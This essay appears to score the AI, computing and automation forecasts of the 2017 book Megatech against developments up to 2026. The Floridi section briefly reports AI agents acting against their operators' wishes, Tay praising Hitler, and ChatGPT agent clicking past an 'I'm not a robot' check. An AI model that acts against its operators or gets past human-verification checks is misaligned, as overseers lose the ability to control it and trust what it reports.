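# The Economist's "Megatech: Technology in 2050" (2017): its AI forecasts against later progress

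## The book and how its forecasts can be checked

*Megatech: Technology in 2050* (Franklin, 2017) is a collection of essays and short stories about where technology is heading up to 2050. Daniel Franklin, then executive editor of The Economist, edited it as a successor to *Megachange* (2012), which covered broader trends in population, religion, economics and culture. Its twenty contributors include Economist journalists, a Nobel prize-winning physicist, a Silicon Valley investor and the philanthropist Melinda Gates. The British edition came out on 9 February 2017 and the American edition on 28 March.

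The book was written earlier than those dates suggest. *تغییربزرگ تکنولوژی تا سال 2050* (Franklin and Standage, 2017), the Persian translation of the whole book, keeps one passage of the acknowledgements in English, in which Franklin says the project "took chunks out of 2015 and 2016". The essayists could therefore draw only on what they knew about AI by about the end of 2016.

The book has three parts. The first six chapters cover fundamentals: how to forecast, what physics and biology allow, what limits computing, where investors put their money, and whether innovation still raises living standards as it once did. The next six cover farming, health care, energy, manufacturing, weapons and personal technology. The last part, on society, has essays on ethics, data, inequality and work, and two science-fiction stories. In Alastair Reynolds's "Visiting Hours", doctors move the mind of a badly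 injured young woman into an artificial body. In Nancy Kress's story, scientists give up on governments and set about cooling the planet themselves. Only one chapter is devoted to AI, but AI, computing or automation is important to at least eleven others.

| Chapter | Author | Bearing on AI, computing or automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tom Standage, deputy editor of The Economist | A method for forecasting, which Standage tries out on driverless cars among other things |
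| 2 | Frank Wilczek, physicist | Calculation in place of experiment; AI warfare as a danger |
| 4 | Tim Cross, Economist science correspondent | What comes after Moore's law, the doubling of the transistors on a chip about every two years |
| 5 | Ann Winblad, venture capitalist | AI companies as the newest wave of investment |
| 6 | Ryan Avent, Economist columnist | Whether digital technology will raise productivity |
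| 8 | Gianrico Farrugia, Mayo Clinic | Software that takes over some of doctors' work |
| 11 | Benjamin Sutherland, Economist writer | Military robots and guided weapons |
| 12 | Leo Mirani, Economist news editor | Smart glasses and live translation |
| 13 | Luciano Floridi, Oxford philosopher | The ethics of AI |
| 14 | Kenneth Cukier, Economist editor | Data in medicine, teaching and law |
| 17 | Lynda Gratton, management professor | Work alongside machines |
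| 20 | Oliver Morton, Economist editor | Whether technology has a momentum of its own |

### What AI could do in 2016

The essayists were writing in a good year for AI. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. Image recognition had already passed the usual estimate of human accuracy on ImageNet, the field's standard test. The winning program of 2015 missed the right label in its first five guesses for under 4% of pictures, compared with roughly 5% for a trained person. In October 2016 Microsoft reported a speech recognition system that transcribed recorded telephone calls about as accurately as professionals, with errors in 5.9% of words. All these systems used machine learning, in which engineers fit software to examples instead of writing its rules by hand, and each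 did one job. Products lagged behind the laboratory results. Brian Clegg, who reviewed *Megatech* for Popular Science Books in February 2017, tried for ten minutes to get an Amazon Echo, a voice-controlled loudspeaker, to play Schoenberg's *Verklärte Nacht*, without success. No program of the time could hold a long conversation on any subject or write working software on request. Today's large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text, can do both. They are based on the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in June 2017, four months after the book's British edition.

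### Standage's toolkit

The first chapter proposes three places to look for the future: the past, the odd corners of the present, and science fiction.

Franklin and Standage's first example from the past is the electric telegraph of the mid-19th century. Businesses loved it, criminals exploited it, governments fretted about secret codes, and people made friends and fell in love over the network. The description also fits the internet of the 1990s. Standage had already written a book on the parallel, *The Victorian Internet*, which Times Higher Education reviewed in *19th-century cyberspace* (1998). Many of the chapter's other historical examples are about alarm over new technologies and media. Kodak's early cameras provoked the same fears for privacy in the 1880s as Google's camera-carrying spectacles did in 2013. Critics accused novels of corrupting the young in the 1790s, and later said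 the same of films, comics and video games.

The example closest to automation is the replacement of horses by cars. In an interview, Carnegie Council's *Megatech* (2017), Franklin recalls that cars put carriage drivers and stable hands out of work but led to car makers, mechanics and petrol stations, and suggests that driverless cars will raise similar issues. This history is a sensible guide to how people will respond to a machine that works, and to which laws and jobs it will disturb. It is much less useful for predicting when the machine will work, because it has no bearing on how hard it is to get a computer to drive.

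Standage's second tool is the "edge case", a technology or habit that is already ordinary in one place or group but rare everywhere else. Japan is the main example. By 2001 people there had phones with cameras and colour screens that could show maps and download games, and Western journalists and analysts flew in to watch them. Franklin (2017), in *The five-minute management idea*, singles out young Japanese users as an early sign of what smartphones could become. Kenya is another example. For years a passenger could pay for a taxi by phone in Nairobi but not in New York, partly because most Kenyans had no bank account and few other ways to pay. Standage admits that the method sometimes fails. Some edge cases never spread, and Western smartphones followed the Japanese pattern only until the iPhone and its touchscreen changed their design.

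In 2016, AI had an edge case that forecasters could have found in research papers but not by watching early customers. Machine translation researchers had been using a form of attention since 2014. This technique, which lets a network weigh how much each word in a passage matters to each other word, is the main component of the transformer. A forecaster reading the papers would also have seen hundreds of other techniques that led to little progress.

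The third tool is science fiction, which Standage values for its worked-out scenarios and its influence on inventors. The communicators in *Star Trek* seem to have inspired the shape of flip-phones, and its characters routinely talked to computers long before the Echo existed. Several technology founders, including Elon Musk, cite Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which people and AIs live together without scarcity. But Scientific American's *What a Science Fiction Writer Knows about Predicting the Future* opens with Banks telling an audience in 2012 that it is a very common mistake to think science-fiction writers know anything about the future. Standage partly agrees, and warns that stories set in the future are mostly about the worries of their own day and that fictional robots may have steered real robotics in the wrong direction.

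It is now possible to check how this third tool would have done on AI. Yu (2026), in *Science Fiction Predictions of AI*, listed the main features of how AI actually developed, from the way it learns to the way companies sell it, and marked famous stories against each one. The best overall score was 65 out of 100. These are the top five, with their marks out of five for three of the features:

| Work | Overall score | Language | Scaling | Research discovery |
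|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ted Chiang, *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) | 65 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Ken Liu, "50 Things Every AI Working with Humans Should Know" (2020) | 62 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Kim Stanley Robinson, *Aurora* (2015) | 61 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Robert Heinlein, *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) | 61 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| William Hertling, *Avogadro Corp* (2011) | 60 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Writers readily imagined machines that talk but barely addressed scaling, in which a model gains new abilities as its makers enlarge it. None of the five has an AI that makes research discoveries, meaning new scientific or mathematical results. Yu also found no pre-2017 work that clearly describes the transformer's attention mechanism or the rapid progress from popular chatbots to systems that produce new mathematics.

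Some of the matches are still remarkable. In Heinlein's novel, a computer learns what is funny from two people's ratings of batches of jokes, much as developers now train models on human ratings. But Yu's scores are one reader's judgement, and Yu chose the features knowing how things had turned out. Someone using Standage's method in 2016 could have read four of these five books, but also many others that suggested different futures, and would have had no way to tell which to believe. For AI, at least, science fiction seems more useful for thinking about how people might live with a technology than for predicting how or when it will arrive.

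### Reception, and the case for 2050

Reviewers mostly liked the book but doubted that it lived up to its subtitle, *Technology in 2050*. Mal Warwick, who gave it four stars out of five in April 2017, thought the toolkit chapter set the scene exceptionally well but complained that most of the essays examine current trends instead of looking thirty years ahead, and that some hardly look ahead at all. In Popular Science Books, Clegg objected that new technologies nearly always end up in a very different form from their early versions, whereas the book just carries the virtual-reality headsets of 2016 forward. MoneyWeek's *Predicting the future isn't easy* called the collection excellent apart from a few duds, such as Gates's chapter of barely more than a page. On Goodreads, one reader advised in the book's first week on sale that the essays work best as a picture of the present and of where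 its trends point. A year later, another was disappointed by how conservative the book was.

The complaint matters when checking the forecasts. If an essay predicts that a trend already under way in 2016 will continue, the forecast will probably come true, and its author deserves only modest credit.

Franklin has defended the book's long horizon, though not the timid essays. In the introduction, Franklin and Standage concede that exact knowledge of 2050 is impossible, just as nobody thirty years earlier could have pictured a world with Apple, Amazon, Facebook and Google in it. They argue that a distant date turns attention to the basic forces that will shape the years in between. Franklin told the Carnegie Council that the result is an "educated guess", and has said elsewhere that such guessing is fun and helps people understand and deal with the problems ahead. That is a fair defence of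 writing the book, but timing still matters if the aim is to help people prepare, because a forecast that describes a change correctly but dates it twenty years too late will have prepared hardly anyone.

### Rules for scoring the forecasts

For scoring, a claim is a statement about the future of AI, robots, computing or automation that later events could contradict. This excludes descriptions of 2016, hopes, moral advice and the two short stories. It also excludes most statements that something "could" happen, because no outcome can refute them. An editor or reviewer who condenses an essay can easily drop a "perhaps", so a claim known only from a summary counts as the summarizer's account of the essay.

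A dated claim gives a year or period by which something should happen. Examples are Franklin's remark, reporting Winblad, that some very large AI companies might emerge around the middle of the 2020s, and any description of daily life in 2050. An undated claim gives only a direction, or uses a word like "soon". Nearly ten years have passed since publication, so anything predicted to happen "soon" should have happened by now.

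Each claim then gets one of five verdicts.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Borne out | What the claim describes has happened, in substance and at roughly the scale it implies |
| Partly borne out | One part has happened and another has not, or it has happened only in some places or for some people |
| Not borne out so far | The date has passed, "soon" has run out, or events have moved the other way |
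| Open until 2050 | The claim is about 2050 and nothing up to December 2026 settles it |
| Too vague to score | Informed people could look at the same events and disagree about whether they fit |

The fourth verdict is needed because a forecast about 2050 cannot be marked wrong only for not having come true yet. Less than a third of the time between publication and 2050 has passed. If someone predicted in 2016 that most people would wear smart glasses in 2050, slow sales in 2026 may make that look less likely, which is worth recording, but they do not refute it.

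A forecast that something will exist by 2050 can be confirmed early but cannot fail before then. The reverse is true of a forecast that something will not happen by 2050, which a single counterexample can refute at any time. Most of the book's claims are of the first kind, so a tally made in 2026 will include early successes but not the failures that can only be counted in 2050, and the share of claims "borne out" will overstate the forecasters' accuracy. A claim also counts as borne out when something an essayist placed in 2050 is already ordinary in 2026, even though the essayist was wrong about the speed of progress by more than twenty years.

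## Computing power, scientific discovery and machine intelligence

### Moore's law and its replacements

Tim Cross's chapter on computer chips is the easiest of the technical essays to check against later progress, because chip makers publish their figures. It starts with the first commercial microprocessor, Intel's 4004 of 1971, which had 2,300 transistors, each about 10,000 nanometres wide. By 2015 Intel's Skylake chip had perhaps 1.5 to 2 billion, each 14 nanometres wide. Cross points out that there had been some 22 doublings under Moore's law in between, and that another 17 by 2050 would make the parts of a chip smaller than a hydrogen atom.

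Cross expected money to stop the doubling before physics did. For decades a smaller transistor had also been faster, cheaper and less power-hungry, a relationship called Dennard scaling after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. By 2016 those benefits were fading, while the price of a chip factory, which doubles about every four years, had reached some $10 billion. Cross concluded that Moore's law would soon end but that computers would go on improving by other means:

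- better-written software
- chips specialised for one kind of work
- chips built in layers, with memory close to the processor
- quantum computers, which use the physics of very small things to solve certain problems much faster
- data centres that do the heavy computing for people's devices

None of these, Cross warned, would be as dependable as shrinking the transistor. Progress would be patchier and harder to predict.

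The slowdown is visible in the chips of Nvidia, which makes the graphics processors on which companies train most large AI models. Its P100 chip of 2016 had 15.3 billion transistors on 610 square millimetres of silicon, and its H100 of 2022 had 80 billion on 814. Density therefore rose about fourfold in six years, doubling every three years instead of every two. Manufacturers have made up some of the difference by joining chips together. Nvidia's Blackwell processor of 2024 has 208 billion transistors, but on two pieces of silicon that work as one. The forecast is partly borne out, because whether Moore's law has ended depends on whether one counts transistors per product or, as Cross describes Moore's original observation, per unit of area.

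Over the same years, the computing power used for AI grew much faster than Moore's law. The usual measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to fit a model to its data. Sevilla and Roldán of the research institute Epoch AI estimated in *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (2024) that training compute for the largest models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Epoch AI later estimated that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. That is about 1,600 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3 five years earlier, or a little over fourfold growth a year. Moore's law, a doubling every two years, amounts to only about 1.4-fold growth a year. Over a decade, that multiplies computing power by about 32, while fourfold growth multiplies it by about a million.

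Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by the time they run and the number of operations each chip completes per second. Two well-documented models show how much each of these factors has grown. Google described the original transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), and Meta described the largest version of Llama 3.1 in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

| | Transformer, 2017 | Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | Increase |
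|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 8 P100s | about 16,000 H100s | 2,000-fold |
| Running time | 3.5 days | about 78 days | 22-fold |
| Operations per second per chip | 9.5 trillion | about 340 trillion | 36-fold |
| Total operations | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 million-fold |

The transformer was a small project even for 2017, so the table exaggerates the growth of the largest models, but they grew for the same reasons. Most of the increase came from paying for more chips and longer runs. At a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, Meta's run would have cost over $60 million. Each newer chip also did 36 times as much work as the older one, with only about five times as many transistors. Much of that gain came from specialised circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, and from using shorter, less precise numbers, which are good enough for training. The newer chip also draws more than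 twice as much electricity.

Cross's forecast that specialised chips and data centres would keep computing advancing has therefore proved correct. The forecast about layers has too, at least for memory, since the AI chips in the table have stacks of memory beside the processor. Quantum computers have played no part in the growth. Cross reported that companies expected quantum chips to be available in a decade or two, but also that anyone could already program one of IBM's over the internet, so the forecast about availability is too vague to score.

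The warning about patchy progress has not come true so far, at least for AI, where computing power has grown faster and more steadily than before. Cross did mention briefly, in a chapter mostly about chips, that owners can make a data centre more powerful simply by building it bigger. That kind of expansion accounts for the largest part of the growth.

### Solving equations and learning from data

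The physicist Frank Wilczek's chapter is about what scientists could do with all this computing power. Roman builders put up arches without being able to calculate the forces in them, and most technology before the 20th century came from similar trial and error. Wilczek argues that microelectronics could not have been developed this way, because it depends on quantum theory. Physicists now have exact and complete equations for the matter that chemists and engineers deal with. Experiments confirm the theory of electrons and light to within a few parts in a billion, and Wilczek reckons the fundamental equations would fit in a few hundred lines of computer code. Calculation should therefore be able to replace trial and error.

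This forecast is bolder if "can" means in practice, as it does in the Persian translation, than if it means in principle, which would leave nothing to score. Franklin gave the Carnegie Council a version that is easier to score, saying that discovery can now proceed "much more than in the past by calculation rather than by experimentation".

Wilczek himself quotes the main objection, which comes from the physicist Paul Dirac. In 1929 Dirac said that the laws behind all of chemistry were known, and the only difficulty was that the equations were too complicated to solve. A quantum description of *N* electrons depends on 3*N* coordinates, three for each electron. Recording it at just ten points along each coordinate takes 10³ᴺ numbers. For the ten electrons of a single water molecule, that is 10³⁰, far more than any computer can store. Chemists therefore use approximations. The most popular,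 density functional theory, dates from the 1960s and works with the overall density of the electrons, which depends on only three coordinates. In *Physics in 100 Years*, Wilczek (2015) adds further obstacles, such as tiny errors in the starting conditions that grow until a prediction is useless. He expects these limits to be "finessed, not eliminated", with computers helping physicists get round them.

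The most famous advance since then, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Simulating the folding from the forces between atoms is extremely slow. In 2011 D. E. Shaw Research, which had built a supercomputer for the purpose, reported simulations of twelve proteins, none longer than 80 amino acids. DeepMind instead trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over five decades, together with the sequences of related proteins. In a blind test in 2020 its typical error was about the width of an atom. By 2022 DeepMind had published predicted structures for some 200 million proteins, and in 2024 two of the system's creators shared the Nobel prize in chemistry.

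AlphaFold has saved biologists many experiments, as Wilczek's forecast suggested, but it did so by finding patterns in the results of earlier experiments rather than by solving the equations of quantum theory. Researchers in materials science have combined the two approaches. Google DeepMind's GNoME system of 2023 learned from density functional calculations, which approximate solutions to those equations, and then proposed about 380,000 new crystals that should be stable. Two materials chemists, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, examined a sample of the proposals and found little that was both new and useful.

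Language models can now also do theoretical physics calculations at low cost. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. The model got 49 of the final answers right, at an average cost of under $3. Graders at first marked several correct answers wrong because the human solutions contained mistakes. This kind of work is closer to what Wilczek had in mind, since the model works out the consequences of known equations. But it learned to do this from examples, and someone still had to pose a well-defined problem. Even when a derivation is correct, it takes an experiment to show that the underlying theory fits the world.

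Franklin's version of the claim has proved partly right. Computers have replaced a good deal of laboratory work, most clearly in biology. But learning from data drove the largest advance, whereas Wilczek's argument was about solving equations.

### Floridi and the dark room

The philosopher Luciano Floridi compares the future of AI to a dark room. Someone who walks in may panic about monsters, or may turn on the light to avoid bumping into the furniture. The monster is the "ultraintelligent machine" described by the mathematician I. J. Good in the 1960s, which would far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and people would soon be far behind. Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk had recently said they took this danger seriously. Floridi does not, and he notes that eminent people often forecast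 badly, as Gates did in 2004 when he said spam would be a solved problem within two years.

In Floridi's view, AI succeeds because people rearrange the world to suit it. Roboticists call the space within which a robot can work its "envelope". To wash dishes, people build a dishwasher, a box in which a very simple machine can do the job, rather than a humanoid robot that stands at the sink. Amazon's warehouses follow the same principle, and Floridi expects driverless cars to become an ordinary product once someone has adapted their surroundings in the same way. The risk is that people end up adapting to the machines. Floridi compares this to a marriage between a hard-working but rigid partner and a clever but lazy one, in which the household gradually comes to run the way the rigid one needs.

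The argument also depends on the machines being stupid, and Floridi insists that they are. "We have no idea how to implement intelligence in any machine," he says in The Irish Times' *The AI apocalypse*, which also quotes the essay's description of today's devices as "no cleverer than a toaster". He gives several reasons in the chapter. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which was supposed to get smarter by talking to people on Twitter, was praising Hitler within a day. Some mathematical problems are undecidable, meaning no program can answer every case of them correctly. And if a fire alarm had gone off during the 2016 Go match, Lee Sedol would have left the room while AlphaGo went on calculating its next move.

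The point about undecidable problems was weak even in 2016, because a program can answer a very hard mathematical question without being able to answer every one. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Floridi had attributed AlphaGo's success to a database of some 30 million moves and endless practice against itself, but no database held a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

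Floridi's idea of the envelope, that people will reshape the world around AI, has held up better, though only partly. Lean is a fair example of it. Mathematicians spent years translating their subject into Lean, where a machine can try something and get immediate feedback on whether it works. But language models have mostly adapted to the world as people had already arranged it, reading ordinary documents and taking instructions in ordinary speech. Floridi gave ticking a box marked "I'm not a robot" as an example of something software could not do, because a program would not understand the words. In July 2025 Ars Technica reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent had ticked such a box, while its running commentary described the step as necessary to prove that it was not a bot.

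Franklin's summary for the Carnegie Council adds that "the machines do what we program them to do". The remark is Franklin's own and fits Floridi's chapter badly, since nobody programmed Tay to praise Hitler. A system that learns from examples can pick up behaviour that its makers did not program or want. OpenAI has published a series of cases, 19 by mid-October 2026 according to Fortune, in which its agents misbehaved, some of them by acting against their operators' wishes. Franklin's sentence has not held up as a forecast so far.

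Floridi, in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, describes AI as "successful agency without intelligence", meaning that a machine can act effectively towards a goal without understanding anything. He adds that it would also be wrong to deny that this is a revolution. His view can account for the Riemann proof, though not for the misbehaving agents. On this view, the proof is an extraordinary example of successful agency, and no amount of further success would show that Claude understood it.

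That protects the claim about intelligence by making it untestable. If intelligence means understanding or consciousness, then "no cleverer than a toaster" is too vague to score. If it means the ability to solve hard problems, the claim has not held up. Good's argument depends only on the second meaning, because a machine that designed better machines without understanding would set off the same chain of events. Researchers can measure how well AI designs better machines and study how often agents disobey. Floridi's broader judgement, that human misuse is the greater danger, is harder to test because people decide to build and release the agents that misbehave, so the two dangers overlap.

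### What researchers expected in 2016

Floridi was more confident than the field as a whole. In mid-2016, while the book was in preparation, Grace, Salvatier, Dafoe and colleagues ran a survey, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They wrote to all 1,634 researchers with papers at the two main machine-learning conferences of 2015, and 352 replied. The main question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2061 and 10% by 2025. The median respondent also put a 5% probability on an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction.

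The 2061 date falls after 2050, so essayists who left human-level AI out of their forecasts were in line with expert opinion. But that opinion was shaky. Other respondents, who were asked when machines could take over every occupation, gave a 50% date of 2138, even though machines that do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job.

The forecasts for single tasks are easier to check.

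| Task | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | about 2022 | Missed: a record-setting research robot of 2022 took nearly two minutes per garment |
| Write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade | 2026 | About three years early, with GPT-4 in 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates | about 2050 | About 25 years early: in 2025 DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best human score was 90 |
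| Routinely prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals, and choose which theorems to prove | about 2060 | Largely achieved by 2026, except perhaps for the choosing |

The last forecast needs the qualification because people have usually supplied the problems. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

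The researchers predicted that machines would handle laundry sooner than they did, and mathematics decades later than they did. When Grace and colleagues repeated the survey with 2,778 researchers in late 2023, the date by which machines had a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task had moved earlier, to 2047, which is within the period the book covers.

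## Voice control, smart glasses, driverless cars and military robots

### Talking to computers

Clegg took the book to mean that speech would soon replace keyboards and mice. The essayists were more cautious, and the word "soon" seems to be Clegg's. In the Persian edition (Franklin and Standage), Tim Cross points out that the keyboard descends from the typewriter and the mouse dates from 1968, and expects people in 2050 to use their computers by talking to them. Leo Mirani, who wrote the chapter on personal technology, also thinks typing will look antiquated by 2050, but expects hand gestures to replace much of it, perhaps followed by devices that read brain signals.

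Speed was not the obstacle to voice control. Ruan, Wobbrock, Liou and colleagues, in *Comparing Speech and Keyboard Text Entry for Short Messages in Two Languages on Touchscreen Phones* (2018), asked people to enter short English messages on a phone. They entered 153 words a minute by speaking and 52 by typing, though dictation left slightly more mistakes in the final text. The participants were copying phrases, whereas people composing a message have to stop and think, so the advantage in daily life is probably smaller.

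One of Clegg's two objections to voice control was that it fails on unusual requests, such as the Schoenberg piece that the Echo couldn't handle. Assistants at the time turned sound into words, then matched those words to known commands, and a German title in an English sentence could go wrong at either stage. Language models have largely removed this problem. OpenAI trained its 2022 speech recogniser, Whisper, on 680,000 hours of recordings in nearly a hundred languages, and a language model can often work out the right title from a misheard one or a vague description of the music. In 2025 Amazon began releasing Alexa+, a version of the Echo's assistant rebuilt around such models.

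The other objection was that editing by voice is clumsy. Clegg imagined having to explain aloud that the second "the" on the seventeenth line should be "thee". Language models have solved only part of this problem. A user can now ask for a shorter second paragraph, or describe a mistake by its meaning, without counting lines. A click and a keypress are still quicker for fixing a single wrong letter. People in a shared office can also still hear what a colleague dictates.

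Most people still type. WhatsApp said in 2022 that its users sent 7 billion voice messages a day. Two years earlier it had put the total for all messages at about 100 billion a day, so roughly one in fifteen was spoken. Even that share overstates dictation, because a voice message normally arrives as a recording rather than as text. Manufacturers shipped about 270 million personal computers in 2025, according to the market researcher Gartner, and nearly all of them are designed for keyboard use. Programming may be one of Standage's edge cases. In February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described dictating instructions to a coding assistant and barely touching the keyboard.

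Clegg's version of the claim, with its "soon", is not borne out so far. Cross's and Mirani's versions are open until 2050.

### Smart glasses and headsets

Mirani expects augmented-reality glasses, which lay computer images over the wearer's view of the world, to have replaced smartphones by 2050 for everyone except people who shun new technology. The glasses would show directions as a line along the street, a restaurant's dishes as the wearer walked past, and people's names beside their faces. The American publisher exaggerated only slightly when it advertised the book with the line that Mirani "sees smart glasses on every person's face".

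EssilorLuxottica, which makes smart glasses with Meta, sold over 7 million pairs in 2025, compared with about 2 million in the previous two years together. But phone makers shipped about 1.25 billion smartphones in 2025, nearly 180 for every pair. Most of the glasses also lack a display, the one feature that Mirani's forecast depends on. They have a camera, microphones and small loudspeakers, and they rely on a phone. Meta first sold a pair with a display in September 2025, in the United States, for $799. The forecast that glasses will replace phones could still come true by 2050.

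Meta's new model comes with a wristband that detects electrical signals in the wearer's muscles, so small finger movements work as commands. This is close to what Mirani predicted about gestures. Writing with the wristband is still slow. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Meta's researchers reported that people using such a wristband could write about 21 words a minute by moving a finger as if holding a pen. *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?* (2019), by Palin, Feit, Kim and colleagues, reports an average of 36 words a minute on phone keyboards among some 37,000 volunteers.

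Some of Mirani's smaller predictions have already partly come true. Mirani expected instant translation of conversations, which Meta's glasses and Apple's earphones both offered in 2025, with a short delay and for a limited number of languages. Glasses that prompt the wearer with a person's name are also technically possible. In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, connected Meta's glasses to a face-search website and a language model, and identified strangers within a minute or two. They did not release the software. Mirani worried that the makers of the glasses would be able to see whatever their customers saw, and expected a handful of companies to control the market. In the first half of 2025 Meta alone had 73% of it, according to Counterpoint Research.

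Virtual-reality headsets, which block out the real world, have done worse. Clegg thought the book predicted that they would replace ordinary screens, and compared them with 3D television, which manufacturers were giving up on in 2017. People watching at home also want to talk, eat and look at their phones, and Clegg doubted that they would do this while wearing a headset. Mirani was optimistic because more people were buying new gadgets early and the equipment was getting cheaper. A headset cost about $10,000 in 1990 and $599 in 2016, and Mirani expected the price to fall considerably further within a decade. The price forecast was correct, as Meta's Quest 3S cost $300 in 2024 and, unlike the 2016 model, did not need a separate computer.

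Despite low prices, shipments of virtual-reality headsets fell by 12% in 2024, the third annual decline in a row, and by another 14% in the first half of 2025, according to Counterpoint Research. Apple's Vision Pro, which the company presented as a replacement for the computer screen, cost $3,499, and IDC estimated that Apple shipped about 390,000 in 2024. Clegg's scepticism has been justified so far. Mirani, however, expected the equipment to shrink until it was invisible, first into contact lenses and perhaps eventually into implants, so the criticism that the book simply carries the headsets of 2016 forward is unfair to him. It is too early to tell whether the equipment will shrink that far by 2050.

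### Driverless cars and factory robots

Driverless cars appear throughout the book, almost always without a date. The exception is in the chapter on manufacturing, where Paul Markillie predicts that by 2050 most cars will run on electricity and many will need no driver. In the 2017 Carnegie Council interview, Franklin expected driverless cars to lead to new kinds of car factory, new designs and new things to do on a journey. Franklin wrote later that year that the car industry was "looking ahead to a new era of autonomous vehicles", but gave no date on either occasion.

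Markillie was wise to be vague. In October 2016 Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and Tesla missed the date. Paying passengers can now take driverless taxis, but only in certain cities. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, provided about 15 million rides in 2025. By March 2026 it was selling some 500,000 a week in ten American urban areas. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go passed 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025. For comparison, Uber's drivers and couriers make more than 35 million trips a day. Markillie's forecast remains open until 2050, since a few thousand taxis are too few to count as "many" cars.

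Franklin was partly right to expect new factories and designs. Amazon's subsidiary Zoox opened a factory in California in 2025 to build a taxi with no steering wheel, in which passengers sit facing each other. But most of Waymo's cars are ordinary Jaguars with added sensors.

The safety record is good, with some gaps. Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same cities. The driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian. The researchers work for Waymo, but their paper was peer-reviewed and the company publishes its crash data. A separate study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found 92% fewer liability claims for bodily injury over 25 million miles.

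Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND, calculates that a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without killing anyone to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, the chance of covering *m* hundred million miles without a death is e^(−1.09*m*), which drops to 5% at 275 million miles. Waymo had driven 127 million miles by September 2025, a distance human drivers would cover without a death about one time in four.

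Driverless cars have also made mistakes that a careful human driver probably wouldn't make. In October 2025 the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove round a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Waymo recalled its software that December, after schools in Austin reported a series of similar cases.

These taxis also test Luciano Floridi's claim that driverless cars would become an ordinary product once people had adapted the cars' surroundings. Waymo maps each area in detail before carrying passengers there, and its remote staff respond when cars request help, but cities have not rebuilt their streets for it. When a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars sent requests at once that some stopped and blocked junctions. Floridi's claim is partly borne out, since the cars do depend on a prepared environment, but the preparation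 has been far less visible than in a warehouse built for robots.

Markillie also predicted that by 2050 much of the manufacturing that had moved to low-wage countries would return, because machines would do the repetitive work and wages would matter less. One example was a highly automated Adidas shoe factory near Ansbach in Germany. In 2019 Adidas announced that it would close the factory and use the technology at its suppliers in Asia. Robots have spread as Markillie expected. In *World Robotics 2025*, the International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, more than twice as many as ten years earlier. But 54% of them went to China, compared with 16% to Europe and 9% to the Americas. The prediction that factories would return can't be settled until 2050, but so far companies have mostly put robots where the factories already were.

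### AI in war

Frank Wilczek named three "failure modes" of technology, which Franklin lists as nuclear war, ecological collapse and AI warfare. This is too vague to score as a forecast because, at least in Franklin's account, Wilczek did not say what would have to happen or by when. Benjamin Sutherland's chapter on weapons is more specific. It cites Ray Mabus, then the US navy secretary, who expected unmanned systems, especially autonomous ones, to become commonplace. Sutherland's own picture of 2050 includes spy drones the size of insects and dog-like machines that can run for months on leaves and wood.

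Unmanned weapons became commonplace within a few years. Watling and Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence institute, estimated in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025) that small drones accounted for 60–70% of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. People steer most of these drones by remote control, so their widespread use doesn't by itself confirm the part of the claim about autonomy. The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Several systems that the press calls autonomous don't meet this definition.

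| System | What the machine does | What people do |
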